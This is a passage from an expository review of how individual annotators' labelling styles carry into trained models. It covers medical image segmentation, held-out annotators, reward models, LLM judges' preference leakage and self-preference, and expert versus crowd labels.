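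Either kind of amplification could affect patients. Doctors consider the volume of a haemorrhage when they decide whether to operate, and two hospitals with the same software but different training outlines would get consistently different volumes for the same scan. Shwartzman and colleagues say that the network trained on the junior coder's labels underestimates MS lesions, but this assumes that the senior coder is right, which cannot be determined from the scans.

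They also trained a classifier on the original outlines to identify, from part of a scan and its outline, which of the two sources had drawn the outline. They then tested it on the two networks' output as well. For MS, it identified the right coder 90 per cent of the time and the right network 93 per cent of the time, according to the paper's tables, though the text gives 87 and 90 per cent. For haemorrhages, the rates were 91.7 and 95 per cent.

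The increases are small compared with the variation between runs, so they add little evidence of amplification. The high rates for the networks are much better evidence of copying, because guessing would be right only half the time and the classifier could recognise a network's training source only if the network had reproduced features of that source's outlines.

Copying hardly affected the score in one physics experiment. In *U-Net based particle localization in granular experiments*, Puthalath, Schröter and colleagues (2026) trained networks to find the centres of small metal balls in photographs from a drop tower. When several people marked the same photographs, one (called Alice in the paper) consistently placed the centres to one side of the group's average, and another (Bob) to the opposite side. A third person's errors changed direction from one photograph to the next. The consistent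 offsets were at most about 0.7 pixels in each direction, on balls about 38 pixels wide.

A network trained on Alice's 13 photographs reproduced Alice's offset, and one trained on Bob's 7 photographs reproduced Bob's. Their mean errors against the average of eight people's marks were 1.38 and 1.44 pixels, compared with 1.35 for a network fine-tuned on averaged marks. A network can clearly copy its coder's offset and lose little accuracy when its other errors are larger, because independent errors combine roughly as the square root of the sum of their squares. For example, adding an offset of half a pixel to an error of 1.35 pixels gives only about 1.44.

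### Coding style and a network's uncertainty

A coder's style can affect a network's confidence even when it does not affect its matched score. Vincent, Gros and Cohen-Adad (2021), in *Impact of individual rater style on deep learning uncertainty*, trained a separate network on each coder's outlines in two collections of scans. Seven coders outlined the brain scans of 15 people with MS in one collection, and four coders outlined the spinal cord scans of 40 people in the other.

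The researchers defined a coder's bias as the average number of voxels by which the coder's outlines exceeded a majority vote of all the coders. They measured each network's uncertainty by how much its outputs varied across ten rotated, shifted or rescaled versions of every test image. Differences in bias accounted for 60 per cent of the variation in uncertainty between the MS networks (R² = 0.60) and 93 per cent between the spinal cord networks.

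Networks were less certain when their training coder marked more tissue as diseased than the majority, and more certain when the coder marked less. Vincent and colleagues suggest that generous coders include edge voxels that are only partly diseased, which are harder to predict. Larger regions also have longer edges, where a network is usually least certain, so part of the relationship may be geometric.

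Bias had almost no relation to matched Dice (R² = 0.07), so the networks learned the habits of generous and sparing coders about equally well. All of these correlations are rough because there were only seven and four coders. The seven MS coders are also not fully independent. They came from three centres, and their styles clustered by centre, probably because senior colleagues at each centre had trained them. Four of the seven came from one centre, so they can decide every majority vote if they agree.

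Even so, a network trained on the majority vote was 30 per cent less uncertain than the single-coder networks on average. It also had a Dice score of 0.52, compared with their average of 0.42. Vincent and colleagues tested each network only on its own kind of labels, so these results don't show that the majority-vote network would agree better with any particular coder. A majority vote may be easier to predict because some of the coders' random errors cancel out.

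In *Interpretable Probabilistic Medical Image Segmentation via Gaussian Process*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) also compared bias with variability, using prostate ultrasound images. They trained separate networks on three researchers' outlines and on a clinician's refined version of their majority vote. Matched Dice ranged from 0.678 to 0.840. The researcher with the lowest score also had the most variable outlines, as estimated by a further model of each person's style. But that researcher also tended to mark the least, which can lower Dice even when the outlines are consistent.

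Li and colleagues then altered the estimated bias and variability and compared the predictions with the clinician's outlines. Bias harmed calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is correct, much more than variability did.

### Changing only the size of the boxes

Two real coders usually differ in several habits at once, and each also makes random slips. In *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset*, Wang (2026) changed only one habit. The dataset has 3,288 images with boxes drawn around signs of six diseases. For five diseases, the boxes surround individual patches of damage. For the sixth, mosaic virus, most surround whole leaves, and the median box covers 43 per cent of the image. Wang cut every mosaic virus box down to the central quarter of its area and left the images, the number of boxes and the disease names unchanged.

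The score was average precision, which counts a predicted box as correct only if it overlaps a labelled box enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Wang averaged the results over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

A model trained and tested on the original boxes scored 0.761 for mosaic virus, but it scored 0 when tested against the shrunken boxes. A model trained on the shrunken boxes scored 0.455 against them. Each result comes from a single training run, but the original model's score varied by only about 3 per cent when Wang repeated the training with different random seeds.

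The difference in box size alone can produce the score of zero. A centered box with a quarter of the original's area has an overlap of 0.25 with it, which is below the lowest threshold. The model could find the diseased leaves as well as before and still fail every time. This is an unusually clean comparison because only the label style changed, but few pairs of real coders would draw boxes that differ in area by a factor of four.

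When the coders differ less, the drop in score depends heavily on the measure. Suppose one coder draws each side of every box 10 per cent shorter than another does, so the smaller boxes have 81 per cent of the area. A model that copied one coder perfectly and was tested on the other's boxes would pass seven of the ten usual overlap thresholds and have an average precision of 0.70. Its Dice score would be about 0.90.

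Wang also ran the model on photographs of cassava, maize and tomato plants, which cannot have the grape disease. It still marked mosaic virus in many of them, but the median box covered only 3.8 per cent of the image. The model's tendency to draw large boxes for mosaic virus, learned from the training boxes, therefore depended on what the image contained.

### Recent tests with a second coder

Many recent medical studies use a second coder only to test a finished model. In sleep staging, a scorer divides a night's recording into 30-second stretches and labels each as wakefulness or a stage of sleep. *Fully-automated sleep staging* (2026) compared a model with the original scorer of 31 recordings and with a new scorer who had seen neither the model's output nor the original labels. The model's agreement, measured by mean kappa, was 0.59 with the original scorer and 0.58 with the new one. The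 two scorers had a kappa of 0.54 with each other.

Changing the scorer therefore seems to have barely reduced the model's agreement. But the researchers had chosen 21 of the recordings because the model's kappa with the original scorer was below 0.6, which lowers its agreement with that scorer and makes its agreement with the new one look better by comparison. On deep sleep, the model also agreed with the original scorer more than the new scorer did, which could be a sign that it had copied the original scorer's habits. To measure how much agreement drops when different people score the training and test sets, the researchers would also have needed a model trained on the new scorer's labels.

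In *Fluid and White Matter Suppression contrasts MRI improves Deep Learning detection*, a study of MS lesions in the brain's cortex, models trained on one person's annotations had significantly higher F1 scores against labels that several people had reviewed than against single-person test labels. The researchers suggest that the models found lesions that individual coders had missed. The result appears to contradict the matching claim, but reviewed labels also contain fewer slips, so the higher scores are compatible with matching, as was the higher score of coder A's model in the severity task.

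Testing a model on another coder's labels can also have little effect when researchers do train on each coder separately. *Detecting gaze shifts of moving observers in dynamic environments*, a study of eye-movement recordings, trained models on one person's labels and tested them on all the available datasets and labellers. GazeNet's F1 ranged from 60 to 66 per cent in these tests, compared with 63 to 69 per cent when it was trained and tested on the same dataset. Another model did not always do best on the dataset it was trained on. However, the recordings changed along with the coders, so these scores do not isolate the effect of annotation style.

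Researchers already have sleep recordings that would allow a cleaner test. In *Personalized Scorer Modeling*, Hoseini, Baseri and colleagues (2026) used recordings of 80 people from two collections. Five scorers had labelled each collection. The researchers trained a separate model on each scorer's labels, but used the models to combine the labels into one set instead of testing each model against the other scorers. On the 25 healthy people, a new model was 86.1 per cent accurate when trained on the combined labels and 83.6 per cent accurate when trained on the best single scorer's.

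Each of those figures measures agreement with the kind of labels the model learned from, so the increase may mean only that the combined labels are easier to predict. Testing all five scorers' models against all five scorers' labels on the same recordings would show how much accuracy each model loses when the scorer changes.

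## Held-out annotators and judges in language-model training

The experiments so far compared two or three coders at a time. Datasets for language models often contain the work of dozens or hundreds of annotators, so researchers test the matching claim by holding some of them out. They train a model on data from the rest, then compare its score on new items from the training annotators with its score on items from the held-out annotators. A model that has learned the habits of its training annotators should do worse on the held-out annotators' items.

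Such a test can show a small gap even when the annotators judge differently. Suppose many coders label the severity task, with cut-offs spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6. Two coders disagree on 6.7 per cent of items on average, so a model that copied one coder would have an average error of 6.7 per cent against the others and none against its own. A model that minimises 0–1 loss on everyone's labels puts its cut-off near 0.5, and its average error is 5 per cent against both seen and unseen coders. No single coder has much influence on this model, so it has almost no matching advantage to lose. A large gap is likely only when a few people supplied most of the data, when the unseen people differ from the rest, or when the inputs indicate whose judgement the model is predicting.

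### Annotators who wrote the examples

In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) ran the held-out test on three datasets written by paid workers. For MNLI, workers read a sentence and wrote a second one that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. For OpenBookQA, they turned a scientific fact into a multiple-choice question, and for CommonsenseQA they wrote questions linking two concepts. The researchers trained BERT, a 2018 language model, on each dataset, with and without a code identifying the worker who wrote each example.

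They then formed five groups of five workers who had each written few examples. For each group, they trained BERT on all the other workers' examples and tested it on the group's own. The last two columns show how accuracy differed, in percentage points, from accuracy on a random test set of the same size.

| Dataset | Examples | Workers | Accuracy without worker ID | Accuracy with worker ID | Average change, unseen workers | Range over five groups |
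|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% | −0.8 | −4.6 to +2.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% | −16.7 | −23.3 to −12.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% | −1.1 | −9.5 to +6.5 |

Including the worker's identity in the input raised accuracy on all three datasets, though the gain on CommonsenseQA was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). BERT could often identify the writer from the text alone. When trained to identify the five most productive workers, it achieved F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91 for those in CommonsenseQA but below 0.5 for those in MNLI. One worker wrote 24 per cent of OpenBookQA, and BERT identified that worker with an F1 of 0.8.

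OpenBookQA was the only dataset on which accuracy fell for all five unseen groups. Each group had written only about 40 to 130 questions, and the results varied between repetitions, but chance is unlikely to explain five drops of 12 points or more.

Geva and colleagues also held out the most productive workers one at a time. Accuracy rose in 8 of those 15 cases, perhaps because some workers write easier questions. To separate difficulty from unfamiliarity, the researchers moved 10 to 30 per cent of the held-out worker's examples into the training set while keeping the set the same size. If the questions were simply hard, training on a few of them should barely help. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for each of these workers on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, but hardly changed on MNLI.

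These results resemble the matching effect, but the workers wrote the examples as well as the answers. Suppose one worker tends to use "never" when writing a sentence that contradicts a given one. A model can learn this clue and will then miss contradictions from a worker who does not use it, even if the two workers would agree on every label. Changing the worker therefore changes the inputs, whereas the Rome radiologists marked the same reports. The extra examples may also have helped because they covered the worker's favourite topics.

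Geva and colleagues recommend that different people write the training and test sets. That makes sense for a product meant for the public, because the score then measures how well the model performs on examples from people who did not write its training data.

### Annotators who only rated texts

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) combines five datasets in which people rated texts they had not written. The datasets contain 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people, covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, to predict the rating a particular person gave a text.

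When the raters in the test set had also supplied training data, adding a rater's ID number to the input improved the predictions much more than adding the rater's age, gender, race and education. When the raters were new, neither addition made a noticeable difference. An unfamiliar ID number could not have helped, but demographic details might have. Even with familiar raters, those details had helped mainly when a rater's combination of them was unique, so the model had apparently used them to identify individual raters.

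This is better evidence about labelling habits than the results of Geva and colleagues, because here the habits can only be in the ratings. People rate consistently enough for a model to learn their individual styles, and those styles are not closely tied to their demographic groups. The experiment does not measure how much worse an ordinary model does on new raters' labels, because the two test sets also differ in other ways. A text in the new raters' test set could also appear in the training data with someone else's rating.

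### Reward models and unseen people

Developers of chatbots commonly have people choose between two answers to the same question, then train a reward model to predict the choices. It gives each answer a number, r, and the difference between two numbers determines the predicted probability that a person will prefer answer a to answer b:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b))).

Training the reward model minimises the cross-entropy against the coders' recorded choices. If the coders chose the longer answer in 70 per cent of otherwise similar pairs, its reward ends up higher by about log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The developers then train the chatbot to write answers that get high rewards, which pushes it towards the long answers the coders preferred, even for users who would have chosen the short one.

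*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early test of whether reward models carry over to new people. For its work on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. The researchers split them into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups at a time, and tested the models on the fifth. The models predicted the held-out group's choices with 69.6 per cent accuracy (± 0.9), compared with 72.4 per cent (± 0.4) for contractors in the training set.

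The loss of 2.8 points is in the direction the matching claim predicts. It may be small because each reward model learned from about 32 people, so one contractor supplied only about 3 per cent of the choices on average, and because all the contractors had passed the same screening test and worked from the same instructions. The results section does not specify whether the seen contractors' choices were new to the models. If the models had trained on those choices, memorised answers could account for some of the gap.

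Ouyang and colleagues also hired a separate set of contractors who had supplied no training data and had not taken the screening test. These contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training contractors did, so the researchers concluded that InstructGPT was not simply overfitting to its training contractors. But this was an easy test, because people with quite different styles can agree when one answer is much better. In a direct comparison with GPT-3, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model 85 per cent of the time.

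*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with many more people, using three datasets. The first, PRISM, contains the choices that 1,500 participants from 75 countries made during live conversations with chatbots. In the second, workers chose between two summaries of a Reddit post. The third simulates users who each agree closely with one of ten existing reward models. The table gives the accuracy of a reference model not trained on these users and of a pooled model trained on all the seen users' choices together.

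| Dataset | Seen and unseen users | Reference, seen | Reference, unseen | Pooled, seen | Pooled, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 643 and 643 | 58.8% | 57.3% | 64.0% | 61.0% |
| Reddit summaries | 20 and 20 | 56.3% | 57.3% | 63.2% | 64.3% |
| Simulated users | 1,000 and 1,000 | 78.4% | 76.1% | 86.3% | 86.4% |

On PRISM, the pooled model was 3 points less accurate for unseen users than for seen ones, but the reference model already had a gap of 1.5 points, so only about half of the loss can come from training on the seen users' choices. PRISM participants also held their own conversations, so a new participant brings new questions as well as new preferences. The Reddit workers only chose between summaries, and the pooled model was no worse for unseen workers.

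The results for simulated users show why equal accuracy for seen and unseen users is weak evidence against differences in style. The pooled model was equally accurate for both groups, although the users disagreed a great deal. Bose and colleagues' method, which estimates separate weights for each user, reached 94.3 per cent accuracy for seen users and 93.3 per cent for unseen users. The pooled model was about 7 or 8 points less accurate because it missed users' regular preferences, and it missed them equally in both groups, as the pooled model does in the severity task.

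A model scores worse on unseen users when it adapts only to the people in its training data. On PRISM, an earlier personalised method called PAL scored 70.8 per cent for seen users and 59.0 per cent for unseen ones, even though it had about four choices from each person in both groups. Testing such a method only on seen users would overestimate how well it works for unseen ones.

Later studies often test models on people held out of training, but do not always isolate how much this lowers accuracy. *PEBS* (2026), for instance, trained a reward model on 1,113 PRISM participants and reports 64.00 per cent accuracy on 278 others. Calculating the drop from moving to new people also requires the same model's accuracy on new choices by the original 1,113.

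Random splits also cannot show how a model performs on annotators unlike any in its training data. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) sets a harder test by withholding whole groups, such as everyone from Brazil and everyone aged 50 or over, and scoring an offensiveness model separately on seen and unseen groups. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) compares a general reward model with versions fine-tuned on PRISM participants from one of seven countries. This is closer to the Rome experiment because it changes the training coders and keeps the test coders the same. However, fine-tuning also gives the national models extra data.

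*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) uses eight public reward models as annotators and holds out one at a time. All eight compare the same answers, so the material does not differ between annotators. Each model's choices are also consistent, so every disagreement between models reflects a difference in style. This makes the test cleaner but less like human annotation.

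### A language model as training coder and judge

Language models now do much of this coding. One model may write the answers that another learns from, and a third may act as a judge that scores the result. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked in *Preference Leakage* whether a judge inflates the scores of a "student" model if the judge, or a closely related model, produced the student's training data.

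They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged which of two students had answered a question better. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 questions, the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini got these results:

| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
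|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Both judges compared the same pairs of students, so a difference in quality between the students cannot explain why the winner changed. Li and colleagues summarise the change in a preference leakage score. GPT-4o's student won 55.1 per cent of the time with GPT-4o as judge, which is 19.9 per cent higher than its average of 45.95 per cent over the two judges. Gemini's student won 63.2 per cent of the time with Gemini as judge, which is 16.9 per cent higher than its average of 54.05 per cent. The score is the mean of these two relative increases, 18.4 per cent. The actual win rates were about 9 percentage points above or below each student's average, depending on the judge.

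Averaged over AlpacaEval and a second benchmark, the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair was 23.6 per cent with Mistral students and 27.9 per cent with Qwen students. The Llama and Gemini pair scored 16.4 and 21.9 per cent, while the GPT-4o and Llama pair scored close to zero, at −0.1 and 1.7 per cent. Producing the training data is therefore not enough to bias a judge. GPT-4o and Llama may have had similar preferences, in which case swapping them would matter as little as swapping two coders who use the same labelling rule.

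The first half of this effect is the copying described earlier. A language model learns by minimising cross-entropy on the next word, so the words in the generated answers are its labels and the model that wrote them is its training coder. The copying was evident in the students' output, from which a classifier could, with 82.4 per cent accuracy, identify which of the three large models had taught a student. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

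A language-model judge evaluates someone else's answer, whereas the test radiologist in Rome supplied one for comparison. The student therefore gains from copying only if the judge also prefers answers that resemble its own. The judges apparently favoured such answers without recognising their students, since they did little better than chance, and sometimes worse, when the researchers asked them to identify the students' answers.

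Li and colleagues then had another model rewrite the answers to remove traces of style. With a newer Gemini judge, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent when they neutralised style, 9.8 when they neutralised formatting and 11.2 when they neutralised wording. The judges' preference therefore seems to depend partly on surface features. Some of the reduction may instead have occurred because the rewriting model gave all the answers its own style, making them more alike.

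In one experiment, the large models supplied only labels, which is closer to the work of a human coder. The researchers first trained a student on answers written by people. GPT-4o or Gemini then chose the better of two answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained the student on those choices with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The leakage score was 5.2 per cent, compared with 23.6 per cent when the large models supplied more than labels.

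If that 5.2 per cent is real, it is nearly the original matching effect, because one system both labelled the training data and judged the result. The figure is uncertain because it averages 7.7 per cent on one benchmark and 2.7 per cent on the other, for a single pair of judges. A smaller effect is plausible, though, because a choice between two answers contains much less of the coder's style than a whole written answer. When the researchers only showed the student four example answers, without training it, the score was −2.7 per cent.

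Leakage also fell as the judges became less closely related to the generators, from 8.9 per cent for close relatives, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o, to 2.8 per cent for more distant ones, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Mathematics questions, which have definite answers, showed the least leakage. That fits the matching claim, because a judge's style can have little effect on the score when the correct answer doesn't depend on the judge.

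More recent work has not always found that judges favour related models. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) tested a dental hygiene coach, using larger Qwen and Granite models to judge students built on small models from the same two families. Neither judge favoured the student from its own family more than a control judge from the unrelated Gemma family did. On correctness, the Qwen judge leaned towards the Granite student. However, the students were related to the judges through their base models, and Li and colleagues had also found that belonging to the same family mattered less than sharing the training data's source.

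*CoEval* (2026), a method for ranking language models, avoids bias by excluding any judge from the same company as the model being scored. Excluding these judges did not change the results. The researchers take this as evidence that a varied panel of judges had already solved the problem, but it could equally mean that the judges they used had no bias to correct.

The overlap is greatest when a system produces its output using the same model that later judges it. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) demonstrates this with UMBRELA, a language-model tool that rates how relevant a document is to a query. UMBRELA re-sorted the results of search systems from a 2024 TREC evaluation and then graded the new rankings. The resulting scores were inflated compared with those based on human judgements, which gave the same systems only 0.68 to 0.72 on NDCG, a ranking measure with a maximum of 1. The systems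 did not have to learn UMBRELA's style from examples, because UMBRELA had produced the rankings itself. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) notes that many researchers warn of this circularity but few have measured it.

### A judge's preference for its own writing

A judge may also favour answers it wrote, which researchers call self-preference or self-bias. This differs from preference leakage, where a separate student writes the answers. Self-preference is hard to measure because the judge's answers may deserve the high scores it gives them.

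Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, dealt with this by comparing each judge's scores with human ones. Nine language models answered 596 prompts, and both the models and trained human raters scored all 5,364 answers. The researchers then fitted a regression:

judge's score = α + δ + βS + γ·(own answer) + λ·(relative's answer) + η + error.

S is the average human score for the answer. The term δ allows for a judge that scores all models generously, β measures how closely the judge follows the human scores, and η allows for differences between criteria such as helpfulness and conciseness. The judge's bonus for its own answers is γ, and its bonus for other models from the same family is λ. If β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the other terms are zero, a judge gives 0.40 to another model's answer with a human score of 0.5, and 0.65 to its own answer with the same human score.

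The estimates of γ were positive for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, close to zero for two older Claude models and negative for Llama 3 8B. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. The effects were small, but they matter because good models differed only slightly. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were only about 0.02 apart, about the size of the bias, so the choice of judge could change which one ranked higher.

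These estimates depend on the human scores, and the raters agreed only modestly, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28. If S is a noisy measure of quality, the regression can attribute some of a strong model's real advantage to self-bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues checked this by replacing the human scores with those of judges from other model families and got similar results. A judge may also reward a stylistic feature that the human raters ignore. If its own answers have more of that feature, γ will include the effect, even though the judge would reward it in anyone's answer.

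Choices between pairs of answers need a different correction. Each judge has a fixed number of wins to award, so its overall leniency doesn't affect the results, but the quality of the answers still does. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) recommends comparing different judges on the same answers. Simply comparing a judge's support for its own model family with its support for others gave results that closely tracked the families' strength (r = 0.95), so Qwen, the strongest family, seemed highly biased and Yi, the weakest, almost unbiased.

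Studies from 2026 differ on how common self-preference still is. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight language models ranked eight answers to medical questions. Judges ranked the two answers from their own model family 1.27 positions closer to first than judges from other families did. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna scored its own answers at 0.874 and Claude Sonnet 5's at 0.886, while Sonnet 5 scored Luna's answers at 0.861 and its own at 0.864. Luna gave both sets higher scores than Sonnet 5 did, but the difference was larger for Sonnet 5's answers, so there is no sign of self-preference. The title suggests that the rubric, a written list of grading criteria, is the reason, but a rubric can't be enough to prevent self-preference, because the medical judges had one too.

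Self-preference differs from the matching effect because no model has learned from the judge's labels. It may still share a source with the second half of preference leakage, a judge's bias towards its own style. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* with a task that involved no writing. Ten language models chose sets of story constraints from a shared list, then judged one another's choices without being told which model had made them. The choices still differed recognisably between models, but self-preference disappeared, and a slight bias against the judge's own choices remained after the researchers allowed for quality and strictness.

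Chae and colleagues reintroduced a bias using labels alone. Judges scored choices higher when they were labelled as the judge's own and lower when they were labelled as another model's, whether or not the labels were true. This bias does not depend on matching, because changing the label does not change the answer.

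## When seniority and reliability do matter

The best argument for ignoring seniority is that a learning algorithm receives only labels, and the test coder's labelling rule determines its score. Seniority can still matter indirectly if senior coders' labels tend to be closer to the test labels, more consistent, or more often correct on questions that outside facts can settle.

### School students and professional reviewers

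In e-discovery, the test coder is senior by design because one senior lawyer certifies to the court that a party has handed over the right documents, and that lawyer's idea of relevance is therefore the standard. In *Do detailed instructions improve assessor agreement?*, a talk on an experiment with human reviewers, Webber (2012) calls this person the topic authority and treats any disagreement with them as error.

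Webber asked two final-year high-school students to judge documents about the destruction or retention of evidence, a topic from the TREC Legal Track. They judged one batch of about 234 documents using only a short statement of the topic, and another using five pages of guidelines by the topic authority. Their kappas with the authority were 0.454 and 0.710 with the short statement, and 0.555 and 0.637 with the guidelines. The professional reviewers, who had legal training, had a kappa of 0.320.

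These figures come from sets of documents with different proportions of relevant material, which alone can change kappa a great deal. The professionals' kappa covers everything they reviewed for the topic, of which only about 3 per cent was relevant, while half of the students' documents were relevant. In a sample where half the documents are relevant, a kappa of 0.555 means agreement on about 78 per cent of documents. A coder who agreed with the authority on 78 per cent of the relevant documents and 78 per cent of the irrelevant ones would have a kappa of only about 0.13 in a collection where 3 per cent are relevant.

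Other differences favour the professionals. Participants in the evaluation had appealed against the official label on about 80 per cent of the students' documents, so these were probably hard. When nobody appealed, the professional reviewer's label became the official answer, so the professionals agreed with it automatically. The experiment therefore can't establish which group judged more like the senior lawyer, but it shows that people without legal training can agree with a senior lawyer fairly well. Two students are also a very small sample, as eDiscovery Daily Blog's *eDiscovery Trends* objected.

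Legal training doesn't guarantee agreement. Webber cites a re-review of documents from a real case by two teams from a professional review firm. The teams had kappas of 0.16 and 0.15 with the original lawyers and 0.24 with each other. Six master's students in information science, who met regularly while judging a different collection, reached 0.69.

### Seniority as a clue to matching

A developer who has not measured agreement may still have reason to prefer a senior coder. If the test coder is a senior lawyer, a colleague of the same generation and training may judge more like that lawyer than a new recruit would.

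The prediction depends on shared training, however. A junior coder taught by the test coder may match the test coder's style better than a senior coder from elsewhere does. In the study by Vincent and colleagues, the seven MS coders' styles clustered by hospital centre. Shwartzman and colleagues used two MS coders, and when the less experienced one supplied the test outlines, training on the more experienced one lowered the score.

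Written instructions may not be enough to pass on a senior coder's style. Webber's guidelines produced no significant rise in agreement with the authority. Reviewing documents together had more effect. One student, whose kappa had been 0.454 with the short statement, reached 0.677 after going through the batch again with the other student, whose kappa barely changed. Webber suspected that the first student had simply been drawn towards the second's view.

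Webber also suggested that people may find it easier to convey their idea of relevance to an algorithm through examples than to another person through instructions. If so, the authority should label at least some of the training documents. This is consistent with the loss Webber and Pickens found when somebody else labeled them. The argument doesn't apply to a second senior lawyer, who would need to show the same agreement on a shared sample as anyone else.

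### Self-consistency and the number of labels

Reliability affects a model more directly than rank does, because an erratic coder's labels contain less information. Suppose that a coder has a rule for choosing between two labels but departs from it at random on a fraction ρ of items. If the coder labels everything twice, the two versions agree at a rate of

r = (1 − ρ)² + ρ², so that 2r − 1 = (1 − 2ρ)².

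The number of examples needed to identify a coder's usual answer with a given confidence is roughly proportional to 1/(1 − 2ρ)², or 1/(2r − 1), where ρ is the chance that the coder departs from their usual answer and r is the chance that they repeat a label when they see the same item again. A coder who repeats 70 per cent of their labels therefore has to label about twice as many items as one who repeats 90 per cent.

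When the 16 crowdworkers in Abercrombie and colleagues' experiment labelled the same items again after two weeks, they gave the same label between 67.5 and 81.5 per cent of the time. By the same formula, the least consistent worker would need to label about 1.8 times as many items as the most consistent. This ratio probably overstates the real difference between them, because each person's rate comes from 200 items. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points between workers, and the observed one was 4.3.

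Reliability matters when labels are scarce, because a consistent colleague can then be the better training coder, even if their rule differs slightly from the test coder's.

It is much less clear that senior people are more consistent. Harbison, Grossman and colleagues watched experienced barristers review documents for a major Irish lawsuit (*Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*) and found several unusual patterns of behaviour that could have affected the results if unnoticed. Few studies measure consistency directly. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how well coders agreed with themselves.

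More than a quarter of those 56 papers didn't make clear how long the coders waited before labelling again. The interval matters because a coder who repeats a label after a few minutes may just remember it. In one of the reviewed studies, consistency fell steadily as the interval grew from one week to two weeks to a month.

*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, carefully distinguishes inconsistency within a coder from disagreement between coders, which some writers treat as the same problem. But it then describes their combined effect as random noise. That description fits a tired radiologist's inconsistent labels, but not the disagreement between two radiologists with different thresholds, which is systematic.

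### Many non-experts and one expert

An expert's labels are also expensive, and the same money may buy many more from other people. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, tested this with news headlines that six experts had rated for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and overall positive or negative feeling. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, a total of two dollars for 7,000 ratings, ten for each of 100 headlines on each of the seven scales.

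The individual workers were clearly worse at matching the experts. An expert's ratings correlated with the other experts' ratings at 0.580 on average, while a worker's correlated with the experts' at 0.433.

Snow and colleagues then trained a simple model on the 100 headlines. It scored each word as the average rating of the headlines that contained it, and rated a new headline by averaging its words' scores. They trained a separate version on each expert's ratings and tested it on 900 other headlines, using the average rating of the other five experts as the standard. They scored models trained on the workers' ratings against the same standards.

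Models trained on a single expert's ratings had an average correlation of 0.122 with the standard. Models trained on one worker rating per headline reached 0.137, and models trained on all ten reached 0.191. Models trained on a single set of worker ratings beat the single-expert models on five of the seven scales. Models trained on all ten sets fell short only on joy, at 0.125 against 0.130 for the single-expert models.

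The result for one set is surprising because the set contains no more ratings than the expert supplied. Snow and colleagues suggested that every individual, including an expert, has a strong bias, and that the biases of the several workers who contribute to a set partly cancel. One expert's ratings have the same bias across all 100 headlines, so a model trained on them learns it.

They did not test this explanation, and all the correlations are low, but it fits the matching claim well. The test standard always left out the expert who had supplied the training ratings. An average of five people has little individual style, so a mixture of workers may resemble it more closely than any one expert does. Testing each expert's model on that expert's own ratings could have reversed the ranking.

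A few expert labels can also make cheap ones more useful. On two other tasks, Snow and colleagues used expert-labelled examples to estimate how often each worker gave each answer, and weighted the votes accordingly. Compared with simple majority voting, this raised agreement with the expert labels by an average of 4.0 percentage points on one task and 3.4 on the other.

In a more recent parallel from pathology, software produced the labels instead of a crowd. *Automatic labels are as effective as manual labels in digital pathology* reports that image classifiers trained on automatically extracted labels performed as well as those trained on manual labels. The classifiers tolerated about 10 per cent wrong labels on a task with two possible answers and about 20 per cent on tasks with more. *Fully Automated Wound Tissue Segmentation Using Deep Learning on Mobile Devices* cites several studies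 in which models trained on labels from many non-experts matched experts at segmenting medical images, and suggests that networks learn the patterns common across a dataset.

A large crowd therefore dilutes habits unique to one person but keeps those that most members share. In the skin-cancer study described next, an average of 21 dermatologists voted on each image, and the majority was still wrong about a third of the time.

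### When a biopsy sets the standard

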